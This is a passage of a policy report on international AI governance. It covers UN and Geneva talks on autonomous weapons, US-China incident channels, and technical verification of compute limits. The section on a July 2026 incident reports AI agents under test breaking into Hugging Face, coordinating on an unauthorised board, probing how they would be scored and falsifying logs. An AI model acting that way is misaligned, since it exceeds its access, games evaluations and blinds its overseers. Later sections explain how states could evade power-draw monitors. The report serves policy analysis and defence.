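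The UN General Assembly can reach far more countries, but its resolutions on military AI are only recommendations. In December 2024 it voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, to affirm that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal discussions in Geneva.

The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits. Its 40 members may deal only with non-military matters. That restriction probably made the panel easier for governments to accept, but it is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have both civilian and military uses. The panel can report that a model is good at finding software flaws, but it cannot examine how an army uses that model. Despite the restriction,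 the US voted against appointing the members in February 2026.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can at least cite the other's account. Britain, France and the US had made a similar promise in 2022.

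Like the nuclear clause in the US Senate's defence bill, the promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret radar data and estimate whether an attack is under way, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have little other information.

Neither leader gave up much in Lima, since neither would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. The promise is therefore fairly believable even without inspections, but it also constrains little. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in the wider systems used to command nuclear forces and communicate with them. More than 110 states supported it, but the US, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

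### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The only negotiations that could produce a binding treaty on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which opened for signature in 1981. States restrict each kind of weapon by adding a protocol to the convention, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each party had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a text would fail about 72% of the time.

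States began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and agreed in 2016 to set up a group of government experts. From 2024 the group's task was to work out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Governments could therefore work on the text without first deciding whether it would bind them.

Support for starting negotiations grew quickly. At the experts' session in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). The UN General Assembly then urged the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026 over 70 states were ready, including 66 parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the parties, which would be enough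 in a majority vote. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

The review conference that received the report opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Russia objected to the agenda and to the presence of observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the others talked informally (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called restrictions "premature" (EconoTimes, *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear*, 2026).

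Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, with the expert group to report back in 2028. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted one softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the mandate a "concrete result", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

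Thöni has a point, since the experts' mandate has expanded from writing elements of an instrument to working out the instrument itself. But any party can still refuse the result in 2028, and the decision doesn't restrict the weapons armies field before then.

Accounts of the conference agree that Russia was the main obstacle but differ about the others. EU diplomats told Politico that the US, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. The Guardian's report, relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, puts France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law and describes China and Iran as supportive of a new protocol or open to one. It also says that diplomats accused the Russians of bad faith but saw the Americans as looking for a compromise. China may have risked little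 by being open to a protocol, because it did not have to commit itself while Russia was blocking everyone. It has previously favoured banning only a narrow class of weapons, such as ones that nobody could stop after launch.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as many did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. Russia could not veto it there. But the US, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too. Its members would then mostly be states that are not leading the development of such weapons.

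Much of military AI would fall outside even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN's description of these weapons is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, so it also excludes a language model that proposes targets for officers to approve. It doesn't cover the training of such a model either.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but held only one round under President Biden. Talks resumed in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, and the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

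After the summit both governments announced two things, a dialogue and an incident channel. China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed on a "China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and on "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the wording that The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes. Both governments expected the next exchange by or in November. The White House text is nearly the same but uses "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, and states that both leaders agreed to adopt it. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

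The omissions in both texts matter more than the disagreement over the name. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, and neither government has published a threshold for using the channel or named the people who will run it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

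Bessent described an ambitious agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither subject.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). There is no clear public record that the new dialogue held a separate session or that a channel was finished.

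Bessent made the most concrete claim, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described this in two ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

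The first version could affect every shot an autonomous drone fires. The second would permit nearly everything armies now do, because a president or general still decides to start a campaign. The Chinese account in Global Times includes only general remarks by Xi about human control. Until Beijing confirms a text, this is weaker than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. The American delegation in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion that week but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

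### How an incident channel would have worked in July

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. The research group METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

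The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a similar platform in China, the US and Chinese governments might have needed an incident channel before OpenAI made that finding.

For the first nine days, Washington would have had nothing to report. Chinese investigators might have seen hundreds of coordinated programs attack an important technology company from American computers and then hide what they had done, which would have looked much like an intelligence operation. An alert system that relies on the responsible country to report first would have produced no alert during the most dangerous period, so the affected country also needs a way to ask. Beijing could have sent a question on 13 July, and Washington could have told every American developer to check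 its running agents within a day.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. If that law had covered this attack, OpenAI's deadline would have been 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. The law may not have covered it, because its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. Reports under the law also go to a state agency rather than to the federal government.

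The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents to report. The table compares three possible thresholds using the July attack and a June case in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

| Event that requires an alert | Attack like the one in July | Entry into the health statistics service |
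|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to a system in the other country (Triolo) | Alert | Alert |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down (Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution) | Probably no alert | No alert |
| A threat to national security (the US proposal before the summit) | A matter of judgement | A matter of judgement |

Unauthorised access is a better trigger for alerts than harm. A threshold based on harm would keep the number of alerts low, but it would miss many cases that a rival could mistake for espionage. Unauthorised access is also easier to establish than a threat to national security. Governments could report minor cases in a weekly list and keep urgent alerts for attacks that are still under way or involve critical systems.

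An incident channel depends on someone receiving the alert and knowing whom to notify. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the warning did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time. Governments can also choose not to answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

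Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Washington and Moscow have had a similar arrangement since the late 1980s, when they opened nuclear risk reduction centres staffed day and night. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Staff would therefore need the authority to bypass several layers of officials, and Chinese officials might find that authority especially hard to use.

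Whether the other side believes the alert depends on what it contains. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 20% chance that Washington had ordered the attack. If the US would claim an accident after every real accident and after 95% of deliberate attacks, that claim would lower Beijing's estimate only to 19%. If the US also handed over technical records that it could produce for 90% of real accidents but could fake for only 10% of deliberate attacks, the estimate would fall below 3%.

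These numbers are invented, but good evidence is more convincing than a bare denial. It is also hard to provide. The agents had tampered with logs, so even honest American officials might have lacked convincing records. OpenAI's records of how the agents planned the attack would have been more persuasive, but they would also have shown a rival how an advanced American model breaks into networks. Chan has suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. For an attack like this, that might include the start time, the addresses the agents used and whether they were still running. It might leave out the software flaws they had exploited, although the victim would need to know those to repair its systems.

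An outside investigation can add credibility, but it takes time. METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. China would also have had reason to distrust an investigation by an American group working with an American company.

Neither government has said publicly what should happen after an alert. A 1971 American-Soviet agreement offers a partial model. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons, and to try to make the weapon harmless. An AI version could require the responsible country to stop the agents, confirm that they had stopped and send further findings by a fixed date, while the other country held off retaliating. A delay of a day or two in retaliating would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own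 agents.

A channel built around companies would leave out the incidents that worry rival governments most. If the agents had belonged to the National Security Agency or the Chinese military, no company would have had to report them. An alert would have exposed a secret programme, so the agency or military responsible might have preferred to let the victim blame criminals. The planned memorandum between the armed forces could cover such cases, but only if both militaries agreed to admit when agents were theirs.

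### Building trust or replacing limits with talk

Supporters of the US-China channel mostly make modest claims for it. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called it "a step in the right direction" because it is unclear how either government would otherwise convince the other that an incident was not an attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talks could still help both sides understand the risks. An alert system doesn't require either state to slow its AI development or show its model weights to inspectors, so it avoids the worst of the security dilemma.

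Repeated use could also build some trust. If a government reports an embarrassing incident that its rival had not noticed, it gives up something, which makes its next report easier to believe. The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging, since the accident agreement of 1971 came eight months before the first Soviet-American limits on nuclear arms. But the same talks produced both, so the order doesn't prove that the smaller measure made the larger one possible.

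Critics fear that governments will hold talks instead of setting limits. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, said after the Geneva conference that states had "agreed it is sufficient to just talk" while the weapons "enable atrocities", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive but acknowledged that people could see the outcome either way.

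Tegmark's criticism fits the Geneva talks well. Dozens of states were ready to negotiate binding rules but accepted a weaker mandate to keep Russia and the US in the talks. They now have a reason to wait until 2028 before trying another forum, which gives armies two more years to buy the weapons and get used to them. If the states that want limits had started negotiating a separate treaty in November, they might have had a text by 2028, though without the main military powers.

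The criticism is less convincing for the US-China channel, because neither government had proposed a limit on AI that the channel could replace. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The channel would become a substitute if officials started citing it as a reason to refuse limits, and Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests that some in Washington want the dialogue to go no further. The channel also relies on each government to report its own failures. A state secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit would not report it, so its rivals would need another way to find out.

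## Verifying limits on AI development between states

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Nobody has built a full inspection system for a limit on AI development. Researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors would need to know, however, and in 2026 several of them tested parts of the inspection equipment on real chips.

### What inspectors would have to check

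Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP and to test large models for dangerous abilities before using them widely. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into four questions.

| What inspectors need to know | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Hide a data centre, or spread chips over many small sites |
| What are the declared chips doing? | Run secret training alongside permitted work |
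| Which models resulted, and how? | Describe a large training run as a smaller one |
| Do the models and their uses follow the rules? | Declare a model openly and hope nobody notices that it skipped a test |

Inspectors need good answers to all four questions, because a state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If they would catch 95% of secret training at known sites but only 30% of hidden sites, the state would use a hidden site and face a 30% chance of detection. It could also commit a small violation of each kind, so the limits need some margin.

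The checks start with chips because chips are easier to count than anything else AI needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and a researcher can carry a new training method out of the building on a memory card or just remember it. Chips come from very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

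A limit on compute still leaves states free to improve their algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research itself, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use, and Scher expects that some may prove undesirable. Searching laboratories for forbidden ideas would intrude on far more people than counting chips. But researchers often need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works, so controlling chips also gives inspectors some control over research.

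### A compute count

To estimate the compute in a training run, inspectors multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the time. Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they do

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A declared site of this size would need more than nine months to exceed the 10^26 limit. A state would need about 16,000 such chips to exceed it in 180 days at a hidden site. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, the chips would draw some 22 megawatts, about as much as 18,000 American homes.

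Proposed agreements set very different limits. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. The table shows what a hidden site would need to break each limit.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 180 days | Power | Would satellite images reveal an undisguised site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 0.2 MW | Almost certainly not |
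| 10^25 | 1,600 | 2.2 MW | Probably not |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 22 MW | Probably |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 220 MW | Almost certainly |

Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. At around 10 MW, a site usually has cooling towers that are unusually large for the size of its building. At 1 MW, it can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is one public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

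A state that tried to hide its site would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could not fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though a 100,000-chip site would be difficult to conceal. Electricity records would be of limited help. A power company can easily see a 22 MW load, but hundreds of ordinary data centres use more than 10 MW, as do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines.

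The state could also take a year, in which case 8,000 chips drawing 11 MW would be enough. Or it could divide 16,000 chips among 16 sites drawing 1.4 MW each, if it could train one model over the slower connections between sites. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret buildings.

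The chips already sold are the main problem with this plan. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden site with 16,000 chips would need fewer than 2% of those. If inspectors tracked every new chip, this problem could shrink as the missing chips wore out.

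Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, which 2,000 chips drawing 2.8 MW could supply in 180 days. The hidden site's power demand would fall below 10 MW after 14 months. Every state could then obey the official limit of 10^26 FLOP while training models that the negotiators had meant to prevent.

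States could lower the limit each year, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller sites and many more organisations. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely, but they think verification could give states time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. That aim is more realistic than a permanent ban, and it suggests that negotiators should agree at the start on a schedule for revising the limit, before one side has a reason to resist a lower number.

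### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers because each could in principle show whether a state is complying and each makes the others harder to evade.

| Layer | What inspectors observe | What they can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records that chips make of their own work | Which code and data produced a model | Basic versions exist, but not secure enough against a state |
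| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Mostly designs |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other emissions, compared with re-runs of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for what the chips did | Small laboratory tests |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Potentially any violation | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers, and contradictions between them | Potentially any violation | Could start soon |
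| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and stolen files | Potentially any violation | States already do this |

Features built into chips would give the most exact evidence. One such feature, secure boot, allows a chip to start only with approved software, which could keep a signed record of every program the chip runs. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that the inspected state holds and that may come from its own factories. China would have to trust Nvidia's chips, or the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features, and engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These features therefore suit future chips better than present ones.

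Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both states can examine the design and engineers can add them to existing data centres. A network tap copies a sample of the data moving through a cable. Taps between servers are fairly easy to install but miss the traffic between chips inside a server. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to capture that traffic. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and can compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

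In compute accounting, inspectors look for undeclared work by estimating the total computation a state's chips perform and subtracting the work the state has declared. Sensors measure how hard the chips are working. Inspectors also re-run random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust, to check that it gives the claimed results and to see how much computation it needs. A state can still hide work that uses less computation than the measurement error.

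The other three layers depend on people, which makes them simpler and more familiar. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project of that size would involve many possible informants, and a state would need still more accomplices to tamper with sensors or chips. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and that team could shrink as AI does more of the research. Baker and colleagues also mention training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though a state that controlled the weights could remove that training.

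Intelligence agencies can work without the inspected state's permission, and they have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, about violations. But their evidence is hard to use in public, because a government that reveals how it knows about a secret data centre may lose the source, and it may not be believed if it doesn't.

Scher and Thiergart cover much the same methods but put more weight on physical access. They think inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Chips that reported their own location would be less intrusive, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. They doubt that power readings alone can identify what a chip is doing if a determined state is trying to mislead inspectors. According to both studies, most of the technical methods are likely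 to need considerable further research. If states signed an agreement soon, they would have to rely on visits, cameras and interviews, which suspicious governments like least.

### What the 2026 tests found

Several tests have examined the sensors that could be used for verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring by itself cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. This is a fair assessment of monitoring a building's electricity use, but very fast measurements on a single chip show much more about the workload.

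In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Given five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training is recognisable largely because the chip regularly stops to update the model's weights, which changes the current it draws.

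The researchers then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. The software still caught nearly all of the training under three of the disguises, but it did much worse on the fourth until they added a rule designed for it. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. At the upper end, a state would need about 52,000 chips instead of 16,000 to reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. Imperfect monitoring can therefore still be useful, because evading it takes more chips or more time.

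In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) got similar accuracy across nine types of chip without a probe, using the measurements chips take of themselves. But the operator's software reads those measurements and could replace them with old ones, so the probe would be a better choice for an inspector.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one H200 during permitted work and had software flag anything else, so the software needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of secret training that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the chip spent only about half an hour of that time running a model to answer requests and was idle for the rest. The model was also much smaller than frontier models.

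The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trained a model during the recording, even a small amount could teach the software to accept training as normal. It would then fail to alert inspectors to real cheating. He recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and occasionally run training that they know about, to check whether the software detects it. This test could still fail if its training were much easier to recognise than the hidden training.

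It is harder to measure how much work a chip did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy Nvidia's older A100 chip uses per operation varies about 25-fold with the type of number and the data. The same power reading can therefore fit very different amounts of computation. In the worst case, inspectors who had only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed on its declared kind of work. A schedule designed to evade detection hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator was subject to several further restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

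These percentages come from single chips, but applying them to the earlier example gives a rough estimate of how much computation a state could hide. At full speed, 10,000 chips could do 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A 41% margin would allow 3.2 × 10^25 hidden operations, and a 5.9% margin would allow 4.6 × 10^24. The better method could verify a limit of 10^26 operations at a site of that size, but not one of 10^24. Frontier data centres are easy to find because they are so big, but a state can also hide more operations in a bigger site. With 100,000 chips, even a 5.9% margin would allow almost 10^26 hidden operations in six months.

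### When most alarms are false

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, 50 of which are breaking the agreed limits. The inspectors' equipment flags 90% of the violators and 10% of the compliant sites. It will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms are correct.

The inspectors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If that cut the false alarm rate to 1% but lowered detection to 70%, they would have 35 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. They would do better to keep the sensitive test and follow each alarm with a different test of the same quality. About 40 cheaters and 10 honest sites would fail both tests, so four in five alarms would be correct, and the inspectors would catch five more cheaters than with the stricter single test. This works only if the two tests have different weaknesses, because the second test adds nothing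 when the same unusual but legal program sets off both.

False alarms increase with the number of chips. At the rate for Kimpson's single chip, one every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many chips raised one together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once. But a fault or an undeclared legal program could also set off alarms on thousands of chips at once.

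An alarm should therefore prompt an investigation. Kimpson compares it to what the IAEA calls an anomaly, an irregularity that inspectors look into without assuming that the state has broken its promise. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. Each step burdens an honest state more than the last, so it should require better evidence. Inspectors also have to finish before breakout, so they can't spend months corresponding about a training run that takes 90 days.

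Even when a violation is confirmed, the government may not be responsible. A company could break the rules without telling its own state, or a customer could mislead the cloud provider that rents it the chips. Baker and colleagues propose that providers and governments be required to report violations on their own territory. If a government has good access to its data centres but does not report a violation there, its rivals have more reason to suspect that it knew.

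### Managed access to military data centres

Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect. They may hold war plans, intercepted messages and the models that help officers choose targets, and an inspector who saw these could do harm that outweighed the agreement's benefits. Managed access rules let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. The New START treaty allowed American and Russian inspectors to count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the warheads' design. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before an inspection. Logging off would defeat an AI inspection, because inspectors would need to check the computers themselves.

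Inspectors can learn a good deal without seeing any data. Escorted by the host state, as is normal in nuclear inspections, they could count the chips and examine the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart think it especially promising to limit how much data can enter or leave each group of chips, which inspectors could check without seeing the software. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections but a slow link to the outside could run a model that answers officers' questions, but could not be used efficiently in a large training run. Alone, at 40% utilisation, it could do about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 180 days, below the threshold of even the strictest proposed ban. However, the army could still use the group to retrain an existing model, for instance to remove its refusals, and researchers may find ways to train over slower links.

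Inspectors could test a model in a building that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspectors supply and protect the computers, while the host state controls the outer room and everything that leaves it. Once the model is inside, only a result such as "pass" or "fail" leaves. Each result is one bit, so ten thousand of them would amount to little more than a kilobyte, while the weights of a frontier model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. The host would still have to trust its own guards and make sure that the machines did not transmit anything by radio.

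*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of a data centre that turns all incoming and outgoing traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. The host would keep the data and could use a splitter in the optical cable to see exactly what the inspectors were getting. Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work explains it.

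If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. If only 0.01% are false, the chance falls to 27%. Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building or send its answers to anyone outside, but it would not stop the training itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying out disks, and the device would do nothing about hidden sites.

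Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day replace some of the guards. A state might use them to prove that a particular model produced an answer, or that a training run followed the declared steps, while keeping the weights secret. Kimpson and colleagues note that proofs of training currently need the operator's cooperation, and that other researchers have found an easy way to pass some proofs about a model's answers without doing the work honestly. Even a perfect proof about declared work would not show whether the same chips had also done other work.

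Sensors carry risks for the inspected state too. Researchers have worked out the structure of a model from the magnetic field around a chip, so a probe installed to detect secret training could also help a spy. That state would want the sensor's recordings analysed in the shared building and only the conclusion sent to the inspectors.

Governments may reject all of this and ask to exempt military sites altogether. That would make verification much easier to negotiate but far less useful, because any state planning to cheat could do so on a military base. A state with 16,000 chips at exempt bases could perform 10^26 FLOP in 180 days without hiding anything. Inspectors would also have no access to the systems that rival governments fear most.

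The nuclear inspection system has an exemption of this kind. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel submarines, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the amount. States could similarly allow each side a fixed number of AI chips at exempt sites. With 2,000 chips, the exempt sites could do only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. Inspectors would count the chips entering and leaving the sites but would never go inside. The armed forces could run large models there that their country had trained elsewhere under inspection. This would limit what they could train in secret but not how they used the finished models. It is probably the most that the United States or China could accept for their most secret sites, and a small fixed exemption would be much safer than an unlimited one.

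### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

Other governments may learn of a secret project only if someone inside it tells them. Suppose 300 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 95%. With a team of 20, the chance is 18%. If the threat of prison cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that any of the 300 reports it falls to 26%.

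That fear is realistic. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave a British newspaper details and photographs of the country's secret weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. An American engineer who gave classified information to a Chinese inspector could face espionage charges, and China would probably treat its own engineers at least as harshly.

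An agreement could require each state to change its secrecy laws so that staff could legally tell inspectors a short list of facts, such as whether a training run was larger than declared, without revealing how the model worked. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can report false statements. They also propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. If inspectors met 200 randomly chosen employees every year, an employee who reported a violation at one of these meetings would be harder to identify than one who had asked for a meeting.

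Iraq shows how difficult it is to interview scientists when a government is determined to control what they say. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported that only 10 of the 38 people his team had asked for private interviews had accepted on its terms. The war began less than two weeks later, before the inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad. An offer to leave the country with one's family is probably still the strongest protection an agreement could provide, but it does little for relatives who stay behind. A government can also keep the staff it trusts least away from secret work.

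Rewards for whistleblowers would attract more reports, including false ones. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story in its case for the 2003 war. He later admitted making it up. Inspectors should therefore ask a whistleblower for details they can check, such as the address of a building, the serial numbers of chips or the dates of a training run. An honest state would then face one more inspection if a report were false, and inspectors following a true report could find a site that satellites had missed.

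## International bodies to inspect, license and enforce

An agreement on frontier AI needs someone to hear from whistleblowers who know of secret data centres, inspect the buildings, judge whether the work inside breaks the agreement, and penalise the state responsible. Two states can do this themselves, as Washington and Moscow did under their missile treaties. Larger groups usually create an organisation. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration. They report problems to a board of 35 governments. The board can vote that the state has broken its obligations and refer it to the UN Security Council, the only body that can order sanctions that bind every country.

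Three proposals would create something similar for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts both the nuclear agency and the treaty. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club whose members get advanced chips in return for following safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and supplies the full text of a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. All three proposals borrow from nuclear history, which contains at least as many mistakes to avoid as examples to follow.

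### The plans of 1946

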